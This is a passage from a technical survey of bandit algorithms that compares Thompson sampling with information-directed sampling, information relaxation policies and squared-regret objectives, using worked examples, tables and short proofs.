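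Information-directed sampling had between 15% and 36% less regret than Thompson sampling. The policies that did better on the Gaussian problem had an advantage. The extended knowledge gradient was given the horizon, and a UCB policy with an average regret of 53.8 used a bonus that Russo and Van Roy tuned on the same problem.

The two methods also differ in risk, which the averages don't show. On the Gaussian problem, the median regret was 39 for information-directed sampling and 62 for Thompson sampling. But in the worst 5% of runs, regret exceeded 158 for information-directed sampling and 127 for Thompson sampling. Longer waits after bad luck, like those in the table of failures, would produce this pattern.

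The extra computation is considerable. With ten Bernoulli arms, a decision took 0.011 seconds, compared with 0.000025 seconds for Thompson sampling. With 70 arms, it took 0.19 seconds, over 6,000 times as long. The work grows with the square of the number of arms because the player has to calculate how each arm's expected reward depends on which arm is best. A delay of 0.19 seconds doesn't matter in a clinical trial but is a problem for a busy website. For complicated models, the player can estimate the quantities it needs from many posterior samples, whereas Thompson sampling needs only one sample.

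### Against the optimum and the Gittins index

Russo and Van Roy left the Gittins index out of their simulations because they thought its finite-horizon version took too much computation for long horizons. Kaufmann computed it for 1,000 pulls, the same horizon they simulated, so a comparison on fewer arms would have been possible.

The two-pull example from the section on optimal policies allows an exact comparison. The player chooses between a known arm and a new arm with a uniform prior, and the table shows the expected total reward.

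| Known arm pays | Optimum | Thompson sampling | Information-directed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.033 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| 0.52 | 1.093 | 1.041 | 1.075 |
| 0.60 | 1.200 | 1.136 | 1.122 |

Information-directed sampling comes closer to the optimum in the first two rows and falls further behind in the third. In the third row the player should ignore the new arm, but information-directed sampling starts with it 80% of the time. It weighs information against regret but does not account for the fact that only one pull remains in which to use the information. Thompson sampling also ignores how many pulls remain.

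Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, adapt the policy to endless discounted play by changing the information measure and adding a tuning parameter. They show that regret stays bounded in a symmetric case and grows logarithmically when one arm is a known fair coin. With independent arms, no policy can earn a higher expected discounted reward than the Gittins index, so information-directed sampling can at best match it. It is more useful when arms are related and the index theorem does not apply.

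*Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) extends the method to such problems, in a setting where the player sees some circumstances, such as a patient's characteristics, before each choice. The player must learn the best rule for matching arms to circumstances, so the information gain measures how much the player learns about that rule. The algorithm still searches over pairs of arms for the smallest ratio of squared regret to information, and the proof still adds up the information over the rounds.

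## 2010 to 2026: Objectives that reproduce or improve the rule

Information-directed sampling grew out of a proof about Thompson sampling and usually earns more reward. Other researchers asked whether Thompson sampling optimises any objective. One can always invent an objective that it optimises, so the useful test is whether a player who wants reward has a reason to care about that objective.

### Imitating an expert

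Ortega and Braun's *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008, journal version 2010) starts from a problem in control engineering. A designer must build one controller for an environment that could be any of several, and already has an expert policy for each. The designer wants a single policy that behaves as much as possible like the right expert, without knowing which expert that is. Ortega and Braun measure the difference between policies by relative entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the Lai–Robbins bound, summed over the rounds.

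In a bandit problem, the expert for a given set of means always pulls the arm that is best under them. Let α_k be the posterior probability that arm k is best and q_k the probability with which the player pulls it. The part of the objective that depends on the player's next choice is then

$$-\sum_k \alpha_k \ln q_k$$

This is smallest when q_k = α_k for every arm, which is Thompson sampling. In the example where arm 2 is best with probability 5/6, Thompson sampling gives 0.45 and an equal split gives 0.69. The greedy policy gives infinity because it never takes an action that the expert takes with probability 1/6.

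This formula is the logarithmic score used in weather forecasting. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The player therefore does best on this objective by forecasting the expert's action honestly, and then acts by sampling from that forecast. Probability matching follows from the choice of the logarithm. If the player instead minimised the chance of differing from the expert, they would always pull the arm most likely to be best.

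The objective also ignores the sizes of the rewards, so the penalty for differing from the expert is the same whether the arms are 0.001 or 0.5 apart. It places no value on reaching a situation in which the player knows more. The weight it gives each possible history does not depend on the player's pull probabilities, so the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each history. The solution therefore needs no planning, but the objective leaves out the value of learning more, which is the reason to plan.

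The harder part of the derivation is handling the player's own actions. A naive version treats the player's pulls, as well as the rewards, as evidence. Only an expert who believes arm 1 is best would pull it, so after a single pull of arm 1 the player would conclude that it is best and never pull another arm. Ortega and Braun avoid this by treating pulls as interventions, which provide no evidence about the environment, so only the rewards change the player's beliefs, as in ordinary Bayesian updating for bandits.

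Ortega and Braun state that their rule is not Bayes-optimal and give an example in which it is far from optimal. The player is in one of two environments. Reaching a reward takes k consecutive choices of action A in one and of action B in the other, and any interruption sends the player back to the start. A Bayes-optimal player repeats A and knows after k steps which environment it is in. Under Thompson sampling with a fresh draw at each step, the player chooses A or B with equal probability until the first reward, which takes on the order of 2^k steps, or about a million for k = 20. Keeping the same draw for several steps would help.

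Thompson sampling's loss is smaller for ordinary bandits. In a simulation with ten Bernoulli arms and 1,000 pulls, the Gittins index with a discount factor of 0.999 did significantly better than Thompson sampling early on, but the two ended at about the same reward per pull. The Gittins indices took several hours to compute.

Ortega and Braun later defended the rule as more than a heuristic in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (2013). They compare a greedy player to a statistician who overfits, because both treat an estimate as the truth. They also object that maximising expected reward takes computation that grows exponentially with the horizon, and that the designer must do this computation before seeing any evidence that the prior is adequate. These two objections are reasons to avoid the optimal policy when it is too hard to compute. But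 Thompson sampling relies on the same prior, and neither objection explains why the player should match probabilities exactly.

### A player who can see the future

Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2018), in *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, start from the reward the player wants over a fixed horizon. They imagine a player who sees the true means and all future rewards in advance. This player would collect too much reward, so they subtract a penalty at each pull. The penalty must average zero for any player who ignores the advance information.

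Under any valid penalty, the imagined player can ignore their foresight and follow the Bayes-optimal policy, which incurs zero penalty on average. Their best expected total is therefore at least as high as a real player's optimum. An ideal penalty exists that exactly cancels the advantage of foresight, making the two totals equal.

Each penalty also gives a policy for the real player, who repeats these steps in every round:

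1. Draw a set of means from the posterior, and then draw all future rewards as if those means were true.
2. Work out the best sequence of pulls for the imagined player who sees this future and pays the penalties.
3. Make the first pull of that sequence and discard the rest.

Thompson sampling results from the simplest penalty, which removes only the randomness in each reward. The imagined player then earns an arm's drawn mean from each pull, so the best plan is to pull the arm with the highest drawn mean all T times. Thompson sampling makes the first pull of this plan. The player's expected total is T times the expected mean of the best arm, which is the benchmark in the usual definition of Bayesian regret. Heavier penalties give better policies but need more computation, and the ideal penalty gives the Bayes-optimal policy.

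| Policy | What the imagined player earns from a pull | Work per decision, with T pulls left |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | The arm's true mean | K |
| IRS.FH | The arm's posterior mean after T − 1 simulated rewards | K for Bernoulli or Gaussian arms |
| IRS.V-Zero | The arm's posterior mean after the simulated rewards from its earlier pulls | KT² |
| IRS.V-EMax | As above, minus an approximate charge for foreseeing future beliefs | KT^K |
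| Bayes-optimal | As above, minus the exact charge | Usually intractable |

The second policy, IRS.FH, is the easiest to adopt. A player with T pulls left can see at most T − 1 more rewards from an arm before the last pull. So the player draws a mean for each arm as usual, simulates T − 1 rewards from it, and pulls the arm whose posterior mean would be highest after those rewards. In the opening example, the known arm has a mean of 0.4 and the new arm has failed once. With one round left, there is nothing to simulate, and the player stays with the known arm. The player tries the new arm with probability 1/3 when two rounds are left, and with probability 0.362 when a hundred are left, which is close to Thompson sampling's 0.36.

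Trying the new arm with two rounds left is still a mistake, but the change helps. The table gives the expected total reward for the earlier example with two pulls, a known arm and a new arm with a uniform prior.

| Known arm pays | Optimum | Thompson sampling | IRS.FH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.033 | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| 0.52 | 1.093 | 1.041 | 1.067 |
| 0.60 | 1.200 | 1.136 | 1.167 |

IRS.V-Zero does better still in the last row. Even if the simulated first reward of the new arm is a success, two pulls of that arm would earn the imagined player 1/2 + 2/3, or about 1.167, which is less than the 1.2 from the known arm. So the real player ignores the new arm, as the optimal player does. The upper bound for that row also falls, from 1.36 under Thompson sampling's penalty to 1.267 for IRS.FH and 1.2 for IRS.V-Zero, which here equals the optimum.

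Min and colleagues prove that these bounds always come in this order. They don't prove the same for the policies' rewards, although the regret guarantees improve slightly. They also prove that, for any given beliefs and a very long remaining horizon, IRS.FH and IRS.V-Zero choose arms as Thompson sampling does. The gain therefore comes mostly when time is short or arms differ in how fast the player can learn about them.

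One of their experiments used five Gaussian arms with noise standard deviations from 0.1 to 10. One pull of the least noisy arm estimates its mean to within about 0.1, while the noisiest arm needs 10,000 pulls for the same accuracy. Thompson sampling ignores this difference and did worse than the policies with heavier penalties. With 500 pulls, an index policy built on the same ideas earned 94% of the IRS.V-Zero bound, and therefore at least 94% of what any policy could earn. It earned only 88% of the usual benchmark, which makes the room for improvement look about twice as large as it can be.

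*Improving Thompson Sampling via Information Relaxation for Budgeted Multi-armed Bandits* (Jeong and Min, 2024) applies information relaxation to arms that cost different amounts to pull, with a fixed total budget. In this setting, Thompson sampling ranks arms by the drawn mean divided by the cost, regardless of how much money is left. The improved policies instead simulate only as many rewards as the remaining budget could buy, which makes them greedier towards the end. In the paper's experiments, they cut regret by up to 75%.

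On this view, Thompson sampling is the right choice for a player who is about to learn all the means. This explains its weakness when few pulls remain, because the player will then learn very little, but it explains less about why the method works well. Thompson sampling takes the least computation of the policies in this family, and those with more complex penalties improve on it by accounting for learning that the simplest penalty leaves out.

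### Squared regret

Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi posted their work in October 2025, and it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 as *What Does Thompson Sampling Optimize?* They wanted an objective that, like the discounted reward behind the Gittins index, does not depend on a horizon, but does not allow incomplete learning. Ordinary regret over endless play was unsuitable because it usually adds up to infinity for every policy, which leaves nothing to minimise.

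Their solution is to square. Let Δ_t again be the expected regret of the next pull under the player's current beliefs. The squared regret of a policy is

$$S=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Delta_t^{\,2}$$

It limits ordinary Bayesian regret at every horizon:

$$BR_T=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^{\,2}}\;\le\;\sqrt{T\,S}$$

For a given sum of squares, the sum of the terms is largest when all the terms are equal, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. The information-ratio bound implies that S is finite under Thompson sampling. For two Bernoulli arms with uniform priors, S is at most 0.69.

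A player who gets stuck has infinite squared regret. In the opening example, the greedy player loses an expected 0.072 per round forever, and the sum of 0.072² over all rounds is infinite. Any policy with finite S has regret of order √T at most.

Qu and colleagues also explain why they chose the second power. With a general power p, the bound grows like T^(1 − 1/p). When p is above 2, the bound grows faster than √T and is looser than necessary. When p is below 2, it grows more slowly than √T. No policy can achieve that for every prior, so the sum must be infinite for some priors.

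The objective still differs from regret. Ten rounds that each lose 0.1 and a hundred rounds that each lose 0.01 have the same regret of 1, but the first group contributes 0.1 to S and the second 0.01. Minimising S therefore favours many small losses over a few large ones. The policy that minimises S has the best constant in the bound √(TS), but Qu and colleagues note that it need not have the lowest regret at any particular horizon.

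### Why a quadratic objective favours randomising

Let m_k be the posterior mean of arm k, and M the expected mean of whichever arm is best. A player who pulls the arms with probabilities q has an expected regret of M − Σ q_k m_k. The lowest squared regret achievable from belief π satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V(\pi)=\min_q\Big[\big(M-\textstyle\sum_k q_k m_k\big)^2+\sum_k q_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi')\mid \text{pull } k\big]\Big]$$

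where π′ is the belief after the pull. Nothing in it depends on the date, so the best choice depends only on what the player believes.

For expected reward, the corresponding expression is linear in q, so one arm always does at least as well as any mixture. Here the first term is quadratic. Take a leading arm with an expected regret of 0.1 and another with 0.3, and suppose that pulling the second lowers future squared regret by 0.05 more than pulling the first. With probability q on the second arm, the player minimises

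$$(0.1+0.2q)^2-0.05q$$

Never exploring gives 0.01, and always exploring gives 0.04. The best choice is q = 1/8, which gives 0.0094. The squared term grows slowly at first and faster as q increases, so the player explores only some of the time.

The benefit of randomising depends on averaging over the player's coin toss before squaring. Squaring each arm's expected regret before averaging would make the expression linear in q again, and randomising would then have no benefit. Randomising is optimal for this objective because of how the objective counts losses, so it does not contradict the earlier result that some deterministic policy always earns at least as much expected reward.

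### Theorem 1 and its proof

With two arms, the pull probabilities are fixed by the expected reward of the next pull, x, which lies between the two posterior means. (If the means are equal, x says nothing about the probabilities.) Written in terms of x, the policy that minimises squared regret chooses

$$x=\arg\min_x\Big[(M-x)^2+\nu\,x\Big]$$

The first term pushes the player towards the arm with the higher expected reward. The second penalises greediness, with a strength set by the regulariser ν. For the squared-regret policy, ν is the extra future squared regret from pulling the leading arm instead of the other, divided by the difference between their posterior means. If pulling the leading arm also leads to less future squared regret, ν is zero.

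Theorem 1 of Qu and colleagues is that Thompson sampling solves the same kind of problem, with

$$\nu^{TS}=\operatorname{Cov}\big(\theta_1-\theta_2,\ \operatorname{sign}(\theta_1-\theta_2)\big)$$

This is the posterior covariance of the gap between the arms with a variable that is 1 if arm 1 is better and −1 if arm 2 is better.

The proof takes a few lines. The expression (M − x)² + νx is smallest at x = M − ν/2, so it is enough to show that Thompson sampling's expected regret M − x is half the covariance. Write D for θ₁ − θ₂ and p for the probability that D is positive. The best arm's expected mean is M = m₂ + E[D·1(D > 0)], where 1(D > 0) equals 1 when D is positive and 0 otherwise. Under Thompson sampling, the player pulls arm 1 with probability p and expects x = m₂ + p·E[D]. Subtracting gives

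$$M-x=\mathbb{E}\big[D\,\mathbf 1(D>0)\big]-p\,\mathbb{E}[D]=\operatorname{Cov}\big(D,\mathbf 1(D>0)\big)=\tfrac12\operatorname{Cov}\big(D,\operatorname{sign}D\big)$$

The last step uses the fact that the sign of D is twice the indicator minus one.

Half of the covariance ν is the expected regret of Thompson's rule. It equals p(1 − p) times the sum of two average margins, one for the case where arm 1 is better and one for the case where arm 2 is. Thompson found in 1935 that his rule assigns the next patient to the wrong treatment with probability 2p(1 − p), and multiplying that by the average of the two margins gives the same quantity. With one failure on arm 1 and one success on arm 2, the probability of a wrong assignment is 0.278 and the margins are 0.44 and 0.20, so the expected regret is 0.278 × 0.32, or 0.089, and ν is 0.178. The regulariser is large when the player is unsure which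 arm is better and a wrong choice would lose a lot, and it vanishes when the player is sure.

### How much the theorem explains

The same algebra works for every two-arm rule. If a rule's next pull has expected reward x, setting ν to twice its expected regret, 2(M − x), makes M − ν/2 equal to x, so the rule solves the optimisation problem. In the example with one failure and one success, ν is 0.067 for the greedy policy and 0.4 for an equal split. Even a rule that always pulls the arm with the lower mean solves the problem, with ν = 0.73.

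So having this form does not explain Thompson sampling's success, because every rule has it. Theorem 1 in effect equates Thompson sampling's expected regret with half a certain covariance. This identity is useful, and surprisingly simple for a rule that ignores the future, but it doesn't show that the covariance restrains greediness by the right amount. Showing that requires comparing the covariance with the ν of the policy that solves the Bellman equation.

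That comparison is exact when one arm is known. Let the known arm pay 0, and let μ, the posterior mean of the unknown arm, be negative. Pulling the known arm leaves the belief unchanged, so V(π) appears on both sides of the Bellman equation. Write v for E[max(θ, 0)], the expected regret of the known arm. Rearranging gives

$$V(\pi)-\mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi')\mid\text{unknown arm}\big]=\min_q\frac{(v+q|\mu|)^2}{q}$$

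and the minimum is at q = v/|μ|, or at 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. This is the formula that information-directed sampling gives for one known arm, so the two policies are identical there.

Suppose the player's belief about the unknown arm is N(μ, 1). Thompson sampling pulls it with probability Φ(μ), and the squared-regret policy uses v = φ(μ) + μΦ(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is its density.

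| μ | Thompson sampling pulls the unknown arm | Squared-regret policy pulls it | ν, Thompson sampling | ν, squared-regret policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 42% | 100% | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| −0.5 | 31% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| −1 | 16% | 8% | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.11 | 0.03 |

At μ = −0.2, pulling the unknown arm gives up only 0.2 in expected reward, while the known arm has an expected regret of 0.31. The squared-regret policy therefore always pulls the unknown arm, as it does whenever that arm's mean is less than 0.276 posterior standard deviations below the known arm's. At μ = −1, a pull gives up 1 in expected reward, and the policy pulls the unknown arm half as often as Thompson sampling does.

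The two regularisers are roughly the same size and both shrink as μ falls, which gives some support to the covariance reading. However, Thompson sampling's regulariser depends on how uncertain the player is, while the other depends on whether earning reward conflicts with learning. Qu and colleagues illustrate the difference with beliefs N(1, 100) and N(−1, 0.01), where the second number is the variance. The first arm has the higher expected reward, and the player would also learn much more from pulling it, so there is no reason to pull the second, but Thompson sampling does so about 42% of the time.

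### Rescaling the regulariser

Qu and colleagues prove that multiplying Thompson sampling's regulariser by a constant λ does not repair the rule, because for every λ other than 1, some prior leads to incomplete learning.

In the known-arm example, the expected regret of the next pull under Thompson sampling is exactly φ(μ), so the rescaled rule has target λφ(μ). Pulling the known arm has expected regret v and pulling the unknown arm has v + |μ|, so the player can only reach values between these two. At μ = −0.2 the limits are 0.307 and 0.507. With λ = 1/2 the target is 0.196, which is below this range, so the player always pulls the known arm and learns nothing more. At μ = −1 the same player explores 3.8% of the time, even though the unknown arm looks far worse there.

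Doubling the regulariser causes the opposite failure. If the unknown arm's mean is 0.2, the target of 0.78 lies above the range of possible expected regrets, and the player pulls the known arm forever, even though it has the lower expected reward and pulling it gives no information. When two arms have nearly equal means, this range is very narrow, and almost any change in λ moves the target outside it.

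Stretching or shrinking the posterior before drawing is safer than adjusting the regulariser. Every arm that might be best still wins some draws, so the player cannot stop exploring altogether. The fragility comes from writing the rule with a regulariser, and it means that adjusting the regulariser is not a simple way to control the amount of exploration.

### What the Bellman solution gains

With two unknown arms, the Bellman equation has no closed-form solution. Qu and colleagues approximate the solution for Bernoulli arms. They treat an arm as fully known once the two parameters of its beta distribution add up to a limit such as 80, then work backwards. Different limits gave almost the same regret over the rounds they simulated.

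With uniform priors, the squared-regret policy had about 30% less cumulative regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds, averaged over 200,000 runs. Information-directed sampling performed almost identically to the squared-regret policy. Twenty rounds is a short experiment, but information-directed sampling had a similar gain over Thompson sampling in the 1,000-pull simulations.

The gain comes from cases such as a Beta(5, 4) belief about arm 1, with mean 0.56, and a Beta(7, 7) belief about arm 2, with mean 0.5. Arm 1 looks better, and the player knows less about it. The squared-regret policy always pulls arm 1 here, while Thompson sampling still pulls the second arm 39% of the time.

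The squared-regret policy doesn't always outperform Thompson sampling. When one arm is known, it is the same as information-directed sampling, so it also earns less than Thompson sampling in the two-pull example where the known arm has reward 0.6.

Solving the Bellman equation is unnecessary for most of the improvement. Policy improvement, a standard step in dynamic programming, starts from an existing policy and asks what the player should do now if they will follow that policy from the next round on. Let V^TS(π) be the squared regret Thompson sampling incurs from belief π onwards. The improved player chooses q to minimise

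$$\big(M-\textstyle\sum_k q_k m_k\big)^2+\sum_k q_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{TS}(\pi')\mid \text{pull } k\big]$$

The options include Thompson sampling's own probabilities, so choosing this way for one round and then returning to Thompson sampling cannot raise squared regret. By the same argument applied to each later round, choosing this way in every round cannot raise it either. Repeating the whole step brings the policy closer to the optimum.

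In the two-armed Bernoulli simulation, a single improvement step closed about 90% of the gap in regret between Thompson sampling and the squared-regret policy. The same step could be applied to ordinary regret with a fixed horizon, but the calculation would then depend on the number of rounds left, whereas the squared version needs only one table of values. Filling that table still requires computing V^TS for every belief the player might reach, which Qu and colleagues have done only for two Bernoulli arms. They suggest storing V^TS in a neural network for larger problems.

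Even with more than two arms, the squared-regret policy and the improved version of Thompson sampling randomize between at most two in any round. The reason is the same as for information-directed sampling, with expected future squared regret in place of information. Thompson sampling can choose any arm that might be best, and there could be dozens.

The one-number form of Theorem 1 is also not enough here. With two arms the expected reward determines the probabilities, but with three or more, many mixtures have the same expected reward. Qu and colleagues get around this by comparing each arm in turn with the best of the others. The optimisation over x by itself no longer singles out Thompson sampling.

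### When the random draw only costs reward

In all these comparisons, the random draw provides information and also causes a loss. In *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (September 2026), Singhvi, Zou and Bhattacharjee studied a problem where the two can be separated, and calculated the loss the draw causes.

The problem is linear, and each round offers a fixed number K of new arms, whose d features are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The unknown weights have a Gaussian prior, and the rewards have Gaussian noise. The number of rounds grows in proportion to d, so the number of rounds per unknown weight stays constant, for instance at ten.

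Under these conditions every policy learns equally fast, to leading order, because choosing one of K random arms has little effect on the data. A choice among K options carries at most ln K nats of information, and by a standard inequality this limits how far the chosen arm's feature vector can differ from a random one. The average squared distance between them is at most 2 ln K/d, compared with a typical squared length of 1. With ten arms and d = 1,000 features, that is less than 0.005.

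If the prior and the noise both have variance 1, the average posterior variance per weight after s rounds per feature is

$$v(s)=\frac{\sqrt{s^2+4}-s}{2}$$

whatever the player does. No policy can then gain from exploring, and Singhvi and colleagues prove that the greedy policy achieves the lowest possible Bayesian regret to leading order.

Thompson sampling does worse because it acts on a noisier guess. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the weights the player acts on and the true weights, so that c = 1 means a perfect guess. The expected regret of a round is proportional to 1 − c. For the posterior mean, c equals √(1 − v), which they write as q. A posterior draw differs from the posterior mean by as much as the truth does, and independently, so its cosine with the truth is q². The ratio of the two regrets is

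$$\frac{1-q^2}{1-q}=1+q$$

Early on, q is near 0 and both policies do little better than picking at random. As the player learns, q approaches 1 and the ratio approaches 2. The table uses their formulas with both variances set to 1.

| Rounds per feature | Posterior variance per weight | Thompson sampling's regret in that round, relative to greedy | Total regret so far, relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
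| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.95 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.995 | 1.81 |

They find a similar result for a player who multiplies the posterior variance by a factor η before drawing. The ratio of total regret tends to 1 + η over long runs, so extra randomness increases regret. When the noise is almost zero, the ratio for Thompson sampling levels off at 3/2 instead of 2.

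The arms in this problem have fresh features each round, so the greedy choice keeps pointing in new directions and the player learns about all the weights without deliberately exploring. In the opening example, the same two arms come back every round. The proof by Singhvi and colleagues requires independent random features, a prior with no preferred direction, a fixed number of arms per round and a horizon proportional to the number of features. They do not claim that Thompson sampling is generally inferior when circumstances vary from round to round.

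Chapelle and Li's test with advertisements supports that caution. Thompson sampling still had lower regret than the greedy policy, so the variety among visits did not provide all the exploration needed.
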